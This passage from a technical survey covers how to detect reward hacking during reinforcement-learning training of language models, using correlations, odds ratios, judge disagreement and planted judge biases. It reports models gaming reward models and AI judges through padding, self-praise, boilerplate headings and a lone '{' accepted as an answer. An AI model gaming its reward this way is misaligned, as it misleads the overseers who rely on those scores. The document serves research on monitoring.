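The correlation can also be near zero when the relation is strong but curved. In the earlier worked example, where quality peaked at 200 words, the correlation reached zero when answers averaged that length. Yet quality was still rising by one point per hundred extra words at 150 words, and falling at the same rate at 250. The relation between reward and length can be curved too. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that a reward model's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

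Training can move answers far along such a curve. In the runs by Li and colleagues, for example, answers doubled in length. If the slope falls because answers have moved to a flatter part of the curve, the decoupling is real, even if readers' tastes haven't changed. But a team needs the curve itself to work out how long answers should be.

One way to fit a curve is to add squared length to the regression as a second column and subtract the prompt means from that column separately. Squaring the centred lengths instead fits a different curve, with its turning point tied to each prompt's average length. Locally weighted regression is more flexible. It fits a separate straight line around each length, giving nearby responses the most weight. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate how reward depends on length, and report that 300,000 scored responses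 take 30 seconds on one processor. They then subtract the curve from the reward, assuming that true quality doesn't depend on length on average. Monitoring can't rely on that assumption, because its purpose is to test whether quality depends on length, but the same method can fit a curve to gold scores.

The slope can also differ between prompts. Longer answers may be better for requests to explain something and worse for requests to look up a date, leaving the common slope near zero. Bakdash and Marusich warn that widely varying slopes produce a weak overall correlation, and they advise plotting the data to distinguish this case from one where every slope is flat. The common slope also weights each prompt by Σd², so the prompts whose answers vary most in length count most, and those weights can shift during training even if the prompts stay the same. Reporting the slope separately for a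 few kinds of prompt guards against both problems.

Reward ceilings also distort the slope and the correlation. Late in the *DLER* runs, prompts on which all 16 answers earned full reward made up nearly 40% of the batch. If that reward is also the gold score, gold doesn't vary within those prompts, so they add nothing to Σde or Σe², but their lengths still add to Σd². If their answers vary in length as much as the rest, and nothing else changes, the slope falls by 40% and the correlation by 23%.

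What that fall means depends on the gold measure. If only a correct final answer matters, extra words really have stopped helping on those prompts. If the gold score is a rating out of ten and most answers now get a ten, some may still be better than others in ways the scale doesn't capture. A monitor should report the share of prompts for which all answers get the same gold score, and the team may need harder prompts or a finer scale.

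### Noise and bias in the gold labels

Random grading errors shrink the correlation. The *reliability* R of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √R, an effect called *attenuation*. With a reliability of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40. Random error in the gold scores makes the slope estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Error in measuring the feature pulls the slope towards zero. This hardly matters for word counts, but it does for a feature like self-praise, which a classifier has to detect.

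If reliability stayed constant, attenuation would do no harm to a comparison between checkpoints. It tends to fall as answers become more alike, because the graders' errors stay the same size while the real differences shrink. The Kelley–Otis formula, which *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* applies to job ratings, expresses this as

R = 1 − u²(1 − R′)

where R and R′ are the reliabilities before and after the change, and u is the ratio of the later standard deviation of the scores to the earlier one. If R was 0.80 and the spread of gold scores drops to 60% of its old value, R′ is only 0.44. A true correlation that stayed at 0.50 throughout would then appear to fall from 0.45 to 0.33.

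Two graders can check for this by independently scoring the same responses at several checkpoints. The correlation between their scores, after subtracting each grader's mean for each prompt, estimates the reliability of scores within a prompt. Without this subtraction, the estimate will usually be too high, because graders easily agree that answers to hard questions are worse. Averaging scores from more graders increases reliability. If one grader has a reliability of 0.44, the mean of three has 0.71.

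Averaging across graders does not remove a bias they share. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. When given the checklist, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but much less concise and less accurate. A gold score that favours long answers will remain highly correlated with length long after careful readers have stopped preferring longer answers.

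### Features that move together

Models usually change several habits at once. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, longer answers also satisfied more checklist items for safety disclaimers (a correlation of 0.42) and for specific factual statements (0.37). The plain correlation between length and gold therefore includes whatever the disclaimers and facts contribute.

Suppose length correlates at 0.40 with gold, the number of relevant facts correlates at 0.50 with gold, and length and facts correlate at 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation between length and gold, controlling for facts, is then zero. Longer answers are better only because they contain more facts, so padding an answer without adding facts wouldn't improve it.

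Which figure to use depends on the question. The plain correlation shows whether longer responses are better as the model now writes them, while the partial correlation shows whether length adds any quality beyond the facts included. A team should fix the list of covariates in advance, because switching from one correlation to the other halfway through a run would look like a sudden decoupling that never happened.

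Adding covariates also makes the slope estimate less precise. Holding a second feature fixed multiplies the estimate's variance by about 1/(1 − r_fh²), where r_fh is the correlation between the two features, if the second feature explains little of the remaining scatter. That factor is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.80 and 10 for 0.95. If a model adds headings to every long answer and to no short one, regression can't separate the effect of headings from that of length. Comparing responses matched on one feature has a similar problem, because few matched pairs differ on the other.

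### Features that nearly every answer has

Some features are either present or absent, such as a closing line of self-praise. Their correlation with gold has a simple form, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give as the point-biserial correlation:

r = (M₁ − M₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / σ_G

M₁ and M₀ are the mean gold scores with and without the feature, and p is the share of responses that have it. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is largest at p = 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. If responses with the feature score one point higher on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.24 when half the responses have the feature, 0.11 when 95% do, and 0.05 when 99% do. This is range restriction again, and it affects any exploit that becomes common.

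The difference in means, M₁ − M₀, doesn't shrink in this way and plays the part of the slope. When the gold score is also a yes-or-no matter, such as a correct or incorrect answer, the corresponding measure is the *odds ratio*. If a and b count the good and bad answers with the feature, and c and d the good and bad answers without it, the odds ratio is

(a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc

A value of 1 means the feature doesn't predict quality. In the invented checkpoints below, the feature becomes more common while its relation to quality stays the same.

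| | With feature: good, bad | Without feature: good, bad | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers have it | 150, 50 | 120, 80 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 95% of the answers have it | 285, 95 | 12, 8 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 5.0 | 0.07 |

The odds ratio stays at 2.0 while the correlation halves. Although there are still 400 graded answers, only 20 lack the feature, so the odds ratio's interval widens until it includes 1. The intervals treat answers as independent. Near 100%, the odds ratio can become unusable. It is zero if the few answers without the feature are all good, infinite if they are all bad, and undefined if there are none. The same problem occurs near 0%, where few answers have the feature. Pfaffel and colleagues, who fitted logistic regressions to simulated pass-or-fail data, excluded samples with fewer than five cases in either outcome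 group. Requiring at least five answers in each of the four cells is a reasonable extension of that rule.

Pooling responses across prompts can distort odds ratios just as it can distort correlations. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate avoids this by comparing responses only within each prompt. It divides the sum of ad/n over prompts by the sum of bc/n, where n is the number of responses to the prompt. A prompt contributes only if some of its responses have the feature and others don't. With eight responses per prompt and a feature that appears independently in 95% of them, 66% of prompts contribute nothing.

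When nearly every response has the feature, ordinary sampling no longer shows whether the feature predicts quality. The team can instead edit the feature out of some responses, or ask the model to leave it out, and have graders compare the versions with and without it.

### Which prompts, and which responses

If every checkpoint is tested on the same prompts, a change in the slope can't come from a change in the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues used a fixed set of 300 test prompts per subject, every 25 training steps. But a fixed set covers only the situations somebody thought of at the start, and a team that keeps adjusting its scorer to do well on the set will gradually overfit to it. Fresh prompts from the same source avoid both problems but add the variation between questions to every comparison. A sensible compromise is to base the trend on the fixed set and occasionally grade a smaller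 fresh sample to check whether its slope is similar.

The responses, by contrast, must be *on-policy*, meaning freshly sampled from each checkpoint. A frozen set of old responses can't show changes in the model being trained, but it is useful for testing the scorer. Zhao and colleagues compared reward models on a fixed set of human preference comparisons, split by length. Their standard reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, matched the human choice 81% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. For a version trained to ignore length, the figures were 74% and 66%. Because the responses were identical, the difference must come from the scorer. A team that retrains its reward model during a run, or relies on a hosted judge that its provider may update, can use a frozen set to detect changes in the scorer. Regrading a few old responses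 can also show whether human graders have become stricter.

A good result on a frozen set is weak evidence about the answers the model will write later. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on the starting model's medical answers, and it agreed with the majority of the three frontier models on 83% of checklist items. They then trained the model against the same judge. As the model's answers changed over the run, the share of the judge's newly credited items that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

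## Experiments in which true quality can be computed at every step

To tell whether a monitor raised its alarm in time, researchers need to know when quality actually began to fall, but people can't carefully grade every checkpoint of a long run. Several teams have therefore used settings where a program computes the gold score, using a larger reward model, a simulator, an answer key or a stronger AI judge.

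### The curve of rising and falling quality

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the design that later experiments followed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then trained a language model against each proxy.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in mean gold score closely followed the formula

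R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Gold therefore peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gain of βd*. At x times d*, the share of the peak gain that remains is x(1 − ln x), whatever the values of α and β. With no KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. For a run that peaks at step 200, the formula then gives these values.

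| Step | KL, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 200 | 1 | 100% |
| 245 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 283 | 2 | 92% |
| 400 | 4 | 61% |
| 544 | 7.4 | 0% |

Until about step 280, a team watching the mean gold score would have trouble seeing that it had started to fall. By step 400, the model has lost more than a third of its gain in that score.

Fitting the curve to early checkpoints and extrapolating might give more warning, but the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If α is 1.0 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20, and raising α by 5% moves the peak to 26. Gao and colleagues also point out that the formula is least reliable at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. They made only one true advance prediction, for best-of-n, which follows a different formula, d(α − βd). They chose that formula using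 data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

The formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies these methods, using GPT-4's comparisons as the gold measure, and reports that the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the tradeoff between KL and quality, but it didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues found that the formula's constants varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, but they found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues later worked out that relationship.

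The decline rules out the simplest model of an imperfect proxy, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under that model, the mean gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate two other mechanisms. Longer answers may be better within the range of the reward model's training data but no better beyond it. Or informativeness may cause both length and quality, in which case selecting for length adds words without adding information. The experiment can't distinguish these mechanisms because it tracked average scores, not the value of individual features.

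Averages also hide how erratically gold scores can vary on a single prompt. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a muddled one about a tornado (−0.34), and among 30,000 it was a description of a pothole (0.55). The gold judge therefore ranked the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. A reward model used as gold provides a consistent target, but it shares some of the proxy's weaknesses.

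### Correlations from thirty episodes

In a simulator, the experimenter defines the true reward exactly, so it can be computed throughout training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose, and for an Atari game, then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy. For five of the nine, true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

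They then asked whether these failures happened only because the proxy was a poor match for the true reward from the start. They took two checkpoints of a given agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point of highest proxy reward. They ran 30 simulated episodes at each checkpoint and computed the correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but mostly still high, even where hacking had occurred. It was negative only for the traffic controller that blocks the on-ramps.

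The correlation can stay positive after hacking because a drop in true quality shared by every episode leaves it unchanged, as with the line of self-praise. Pooling the episodes may also have inflated the correlation, since light traffic, for example, could raise both scores however the controller drove.

Thirty episodes also give a rough estimate. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With n = 30, the 95% intervals are:

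| Measured correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 0.00 | −0.36 to 0.36 |

A correlation that began at 0.80 would have to drop to about 0.51 for the difference between two checkpoints to be statistically clear. The experiment is good evidence that hacking can coexist with a positive correlation, but weaker evidence about how far the correlation falls in any one environment. Because it has only two checkpoints per agent, it can't show whether the correlation fell before the true reward did.

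### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked a correlation continuously through a language-model run. They trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO on 476 yes-or-no legal questions, with eight responses per question and four questions per step, for 476 steps. The reward was

P = 1.0c + 0.7j + 0.3w

where c, j and w stand for the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. The program standardized each count against the starting model's responses and capped it at three standard deviations from the mean. Whether the answer was correct had no effect on the reward.

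For the gold score, G, a response earned +1 for the right answer, −1 for the wrong one, and 0 if the program could find no answer. Sahoo and Shenk computed two diagnostics from these scores. Their Goodhart Divergence Metric is a rolling Pearson correlation (the ordinary correlation used so far) between proxy and gold over the latest 128 responses:

GDM = corr(P, G)

The Regret Gap compares the two gains since the start of training:

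RG = [P̄(t) − P̄(0)] − k[Ḡ(t) − Ḡ(0)]

The bars denote smoothed averages. The constant k, which puts gold on the proxy's scale, equals Cov(P̄, Ḡ)/Var(Ḡ) over the first 10% of training, a warm-up period in which the method assumes that proxy and gold move together.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 (chance level) to 0.072. Nearly all of the fall came from responses that no longer gave an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 0.900 to 0.109. Meanwhile, average length rose from 107 to 193 words, and citations became about ten times as common. By the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the Regret Gap was 1.097. Sahoo and Shenk interpret these values as confirming that the proxy had decoupled from correctness.

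The length limit probably caused much of the collapse. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the program cut off any response that reached 256 tokens. But the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit within that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many of them may have been cut off before the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of the limit from a learned habit of not answering. The trained model was right on 66% of the questions it did answer, but there were only about 35 such answers, so the 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%.

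### Whether the two diagnostics worked

The correlation between proxy and gold was near zero throughout the run. The proxy counted citations, legal terms and words, and never tracked correctness, so the final correlation of −0.020 is not evidence that proxy and gold decoupled during training. One measurement before training would have justified rejecting this reward, and monitoring the other 476 steps added little.

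This version of the correlation would be hard to interpret even in a healthier run. A window of 128 responses covers only 16 questions. If the responses were independent, a true correlation of zero would still produce values between about −0.17 and +0.17, and responses to the same question aren't independent. The calculation also pools responses across questions, so it is subject to Simpson's paradox. Most rewards can't reach the correlation near 1 that Sahoo and Shenk expect from a healthy reward. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the proxy is normally distributed, the highest possible correlation is 0.80, even when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

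The Regret Gap depends on the warm-up assumption, which failed here. Sahoo and Shenk tested three early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions:

| Step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

All three fall in the warm-up period. The number of correct answers dropped from 42 to 28 while the method assumed that the proxy and gold rose together. The signed gold score hardly changed during the run, so k was largely a slope fitted to noise.

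Replacing the signed score with accuracy would not be enough to repair the formula, because the three checkpoints above give a k of about −1.7, and with a negative k, a fall in accuracy makes the gap smaller. The proxy rose by about 1.4 from step 15 to the second half of training, and accuracy fell by 0.43 over the whole run. With these figures, the Regret Gap would be roughly 0.7, half of what it would be if accuracy had stayed constant. It is safer to fix the scale before training, for example by dividing each score by its standard deviation under the starting model, because calibration then doesn't depend on a period of good behaviour.

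The most serious flaw was that the gold score gives the same average, zero, to a model that guesses on every question and a model that never answers, because the guessing model's right and wrong answers cancel out. On the test questions, the starting model was right 50% of the time, wrong 40% and gave no answer 10%, for a mean of +0.10. The trained model was right 7.2% of the time, wrong 3.7% and gave no answer 89.1%, for a mean of about +0.035. The mean of a single training batch of 32 responses varies by about 0.17 from chance alone, so a drop of 0.065 is nearly invisible on a step-by-step chart. Accuracy, calculated from the same answers, fell by 43 percentage points.

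Sahoo and Shenk also tried a score for how lawyerly a response looks, built from the same three features as the reward. Because length dominated the score, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and stopped distinguishing between responses. They conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. The signed score met that condition and still failed, because two very different behaviours had the same average. A gold measure should count right, wrong and missing answers separately.

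### Stronger judges outside the training loop

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so other teams have measured true quality with a more capable AI judge that they kept out of the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini's grades of each response against a checklist as the reward. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the team didn't use it for the reward.

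The gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, so the gold score was about 28% when the gap was widest. Most of the widening therefore came from the rise in the proxy score, and a team that looked only at the gap would have overestimated the loss in quality.

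In a parallel run on science questions, gold fell much further, by 21.5 points, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Every late response reached the generation limit, so truncation may have contributed here too.

Yang and colleagues also compared the judges item by item. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the checklist items and the stronger judge accepted 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini alone accepted 41.5% of the items, and the stronger judge alone accepted 2.5%. GPT-4o-mini's errors therefore almost all favoured the model, as one would expect if training had selected for responses that this judge overrates.

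The paper treats the divergence of the curves, rather than the size of the gap, as the evidence of hacking, because a constant error in either judge can't make the curves diverge. This argument doesn't cover a bias that varies with the response. For example, if the gold judge penalizes headings more than readers would, its scores will fall as headings become more common, whatever readers think. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a gold judge's errors may change with the model, and they cite the responses as supporting evidence. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

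The decline in the medical run is also small, and part of it is probably luck, because the peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements. The average over steps 400 to 600 was 28.2%, 3 points below the peak. Luck can't explain the much larger decline in the science run.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the checklist items at each training step, so that no single item always earned reward. At the 50% setting, the late gold score was 2 points higher in the medical run and 7 points higher in the science run. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same medical data at the 50% setting, the late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The medical improvement is therefore within the ordinary variation between runs.

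Mahmoud and colleagues reduced their dependence on any one gold judge by using three, from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In their reference score, a checklist item counts as satisfied only if all three agree. They trained models against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and measured an *exploitation rate* every 25 steps:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

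The sums run over all checklist items for all test prompts, and w is an item's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the item now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three reference judges reject the item, and 0 otherwise. If ten items of equal weight gain credit and all three reference judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

The rise from 39% to 65% described above was for the weak judge in medicine. In science, that judge's rate rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates because the panel must reject an item unanimously.

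A rising rate means that a larger share of the apparent progress is false, but not necessarily that the number of false credits is growing. Suppose 100 items gain credit early in training, 39 of them falsely. Later, real improvement slows and only 60 items gain credit, again 39 of them falsely. The rate has risen from 39% to 65% only because fewer items gain credit correctly. A team should therefore plot false credits and total credits separately.

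As a further check, Mahmoud and colleagues used the full HealthBench benchmark, and the results were similar to those in *Rubric Dropout*. With the weak judge, the benchmark score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The formula of Gao and colleagues describes the general shape of the weak-judge curve, but if d grew in proportion to steps, it would have predicted a faster decline, with more than half of the gain lost by step 450.

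Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, sample responses, and compute how probable the same model finds each response with and without the checklist:

Δ = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and checklist)]

The logarithms are averages per token. When Δ is close to zero, the model already writes much as it would if given the checklist. In all four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than these correlations, since any two curves that rise and level off together are highly correlated. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score always peaked at or next to the final checkpoint.

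This measure can't detect a bad checklist, though. In the runs with the stronger judge, Δ kept improving to the end, but the frontier judges, without the checklist, still preferred the starting model's responses to the trained model's.

### A search agent with a five-part reward

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure in training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer factual questions by searching a collection of documents. The correct answers were known. The reward was the sum of five parts: word overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for using retrieved text, and penalties for excess searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The gold measure was exact match, the percentage of held-out questions on which the agent's answer was identical to the correct one.

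Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302, when the run collapsed. The book's own timeline puts the decline earlier:

| Step | Training score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% |
| 1000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% |
| 1302 | Collapse | "Bad" |

By step 1000, exact match had fallen by 7 points, but the agent was still being rewarded for grounding its answers in retrieved text. The problem therefore began between steps 500 and 1000, at least 300 steps before the event used to date the episode. Verma first suspected that responses were hitting the maximum length and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1416. The lasting fix was to reward good search habits only to the extent that the answer was correct.

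A 7-point drop isn't conclusive by itself, and the timeline gives no sample size for these figures. Verma calculates an uncertainty of about ±16 points for a test of 36 questions and ±4.4 points for one of 500. Two 500-question evaluations of a single later checkpoint averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the drop, which Verma attributes to an unidentified difference in the evaluation setup. If the two figures in the timeline came from six data sets with 36 questions each, a difference of up to 8 points could be chance. The later collapse makes it more likely that the decline was real, but a team at step 1000 wouldn't have known about it. The team would have needed a larger test, a fixed evaluation procedure and a rule, such as a change-point test, for deciding when a dip is real.

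The team could also have plotted a rough measure of correctness during training without extra labels. Word overlap with the correct answer was one of the five parts of the reward, so the program was already calculating it for every training response, and it could have been plotted separately from the other four parts.

### Which measurements gave the earlier warning

The problem was detectable from the average gold score in all of these studies, provided that the team chose a sensible score and measured it often enough. In the legal run, accuracy fell by a third within the first tenth of training. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the gold score began to fall about 40% of the way through. This method detects a decline only after it has begun, because a peak is recognizable only once several later measurements are lower.

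The two response-level correlations did worse. In the simulators they mostly stayed positive after the agents began hacking the reward, and in the legal run the correlation was near zero before anything had gone wrong. But neither is a fair test of the conditional correlation, because both compare gold with the whole proxy instead of a single feature and pool responses across different situations.

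Comparing judges item by item looks more promising as an early signal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the first measured exploitation rate was 39% with the weak judge, while the rate with the stronger judge never exceeded 21%. That difference was visible about 175 steps before the weak-judge run's HealthBench score peaked. However, nobody had set an alarm threshold in advance, and the comparison rests on a few runs. The method also requires three expensive judgements for every checklist item.

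None of these studies reports the conditional correlation of a single feature at each checkpoint, so they can't show whether it falls before mean quality does, as in the worked example with length. In the science run of Yang and colleagues, nobody could have computed this correlation for length late in training, because every response had reached the maximum length. A direct test needs a run in which the experimenter knows which feature the model will exploit. The simplest way to arrange that is to plant a bias toward that feature in the judge.

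## Experiments with a bias planted in the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias added to the judge. Each response earns

proxy = clean score + 0.5 · b

An AI judge grades the response against a checklist, giving a clean score from 0 to 1 that serves as the gold score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains the planted feature and to 0 otherwise.

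The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset they did four runs, each with a judge biased toward a different feature: particular wording (such as "empower", or "feel free" in a closing line), a three-part format, a warm closing phrase, or self-praise. In six of the eight runs the feature spread, and the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were warm closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the model produced these too rarely for training to reinforce them.

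### Dating the onset

CHERRL's rule for the onset of hacking combines two signals:

G(t) = mean of (proxy − clean score) over all responses at step t

M(t) = percentage of top-scoring responses at step t that contain the feature

A response is top-scoring if its proxy score is at least 0.99, and a text-matching rule determines whether it contains the feature. The program averages each signal over five steps, from t − 2 to t + 2. It then pairs each threshold for G (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each threshold for M (15, 20, 25 and 30%) and, for each of the 12 pairs, finds the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. The onset is the most common of these 12 candidate steps, with ties going to the earlier step. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

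The two scores differ only by the bonus, so G is half the share of responses that earned it, and a G of 0.10 means that 20% did. M is higher than the feature's prevalence among all responses, because a response with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach the top group, while one without it needs 0.99. Neither signal requires quality to fall, so the rule identifies when a feature spreads, which may be before or after any loss of quality. A live version would run at least two steps late, because the averaging uses two later steps.

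The interval is narrower when the feature spreads more abruptly. For wording on HealthBench, all 12 candidates fell between steps 91 and 95, and the feature's prevalence passed 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. For the three-part format on VerInstruct, the candidates ranged from step 301 to step 443, and smoothed prevalence took 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%. A single onset step is not very informative when a feature spreads this gradually.

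The format probably spread slowly because it was hard to write. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the wording every time but the format only 66% of the time. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread.

### Which features the model exploited first

For each run, the researchers used responses from the first 60 steps to compute the odds ratio between having the feature and succeeding at the task (a clean score above 0.5). The table's last column compares each finished model with one trained without a planted feature. This comparison uses IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

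| Run | Early odds ratio | Onset | Interval | Benchmark points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench, wording | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 3.0 |
| VerInstruct, wording | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 11.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 9.6 |

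The model was exploiting the three features with odds ratios near 1 by step 116. It took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise, which was associated with failure early on. A team that checked the early associations would have had the least reason to worry about the features that the model exploited first. A healthy association at the start of a run therefore doesn't show that a feature is safe, although only six runs support this.

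The covariance formula gives a reason. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that contain the feature, and let D be their mean clean score minus that of the other responses. Under exact reweighting, p changes at the rate

Cov(b, proxy) = p(1 − p)(D + 0.5)

The feature spreads unless responses with it score at least half a point worse, and it spreads faster the better they are.

An experiment without a planted bonus supports the same conclusion. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built starting models whose responses containing the word "AI" were much better than the rest, slightly better, or no better. They trained reward models on GPT-4.1's rankings of these responses, then kept the highest-scoring of 16 samples. The share containing the word rose from 20% to 60% when those responses were much better and from 11% to 33% when they were slightly better, but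 didn't rise when they were no better. In the first case, the word's real correlation with quality also led the reward model to favour the word itself, a bias GPT-4.1 didn't have. The reward model scored the "AI" version higher in 77% of pairs with otherwise similar content, while GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word in 79% of such pairs.

It is still doubtful whether the odds ratio predicts the timing of onset. Its rank correlation with onset across the six runs is −0.83, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The result also depends on the window used. Over the first 30 steps, the odds ratio was 1.01 for the VerInstruct format and 0.78 for the HealthBench wording, yet onset came 210 steps later for the format than for the wording. The same reversal appeared with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Pooling 60 steps can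 also turn a shared trend into an association, as it may have done in Mahmoud and colleagues' data. This matters most for the run with its onset at step 68.

The effect is also too small to explain the delay. If half of the responses without the feature succeed, an odds ratio of 0.55 means that about 35% of those with it succeed. Even if success were worth a full point, D would be about −0.15, and the feature would take 1.4 times as long to reach a given prevalence as one with D = 0. The self-praise runs took four to seven times as long as the three early ones.

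A difference in starting frequency could explain the rest. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with flaws that AI judges already had, such as accepting a lone "{" as a correct answer to a maths problem. They defined a pattern's *exposure* as the number of responses per training step that should contain it and fool the judge:

exposure = responses per step × starting frequency × judge's acceptance rate

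The experiments used fine-tuning to vary how often the starting model produced each of 14 patterns, then ran GRPO against seven judges. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs and the highest starting frequency in two. The time to exploitation was roughly proportional to 1/exposure. The simplified gradient model of Shang and colleagues predicts a similar relationship. In that model, a rare response's probability grows at a rate proportional to the square of that probability, so the time the response needs to become common is inversely proportional to its starting frequency.

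A team can measure exposure before training to get a list of features to watch, and it needs no gold labels for strings that obviously contain no answer. However, the evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and without the fine-tuning, only 19 of its 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns.

Onset also varies between runs with the same set-up. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 coding runs and found that the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five more runs of the same recipe by 24% on average. CHERRL has one run per setting, so a repeat could easily change the order of its three early onsets, but the gap between steps 116 and 460 is much harder to attribute to chance.

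The early odds ratio may be a better guide to damage. In both datasets, self-praise had the lowest odds ratio and cost the most benchmark points. Under exact reweighting, the mean clean score changes at the rate

Var(clean score) + 0.5 · p(1 − p) · D

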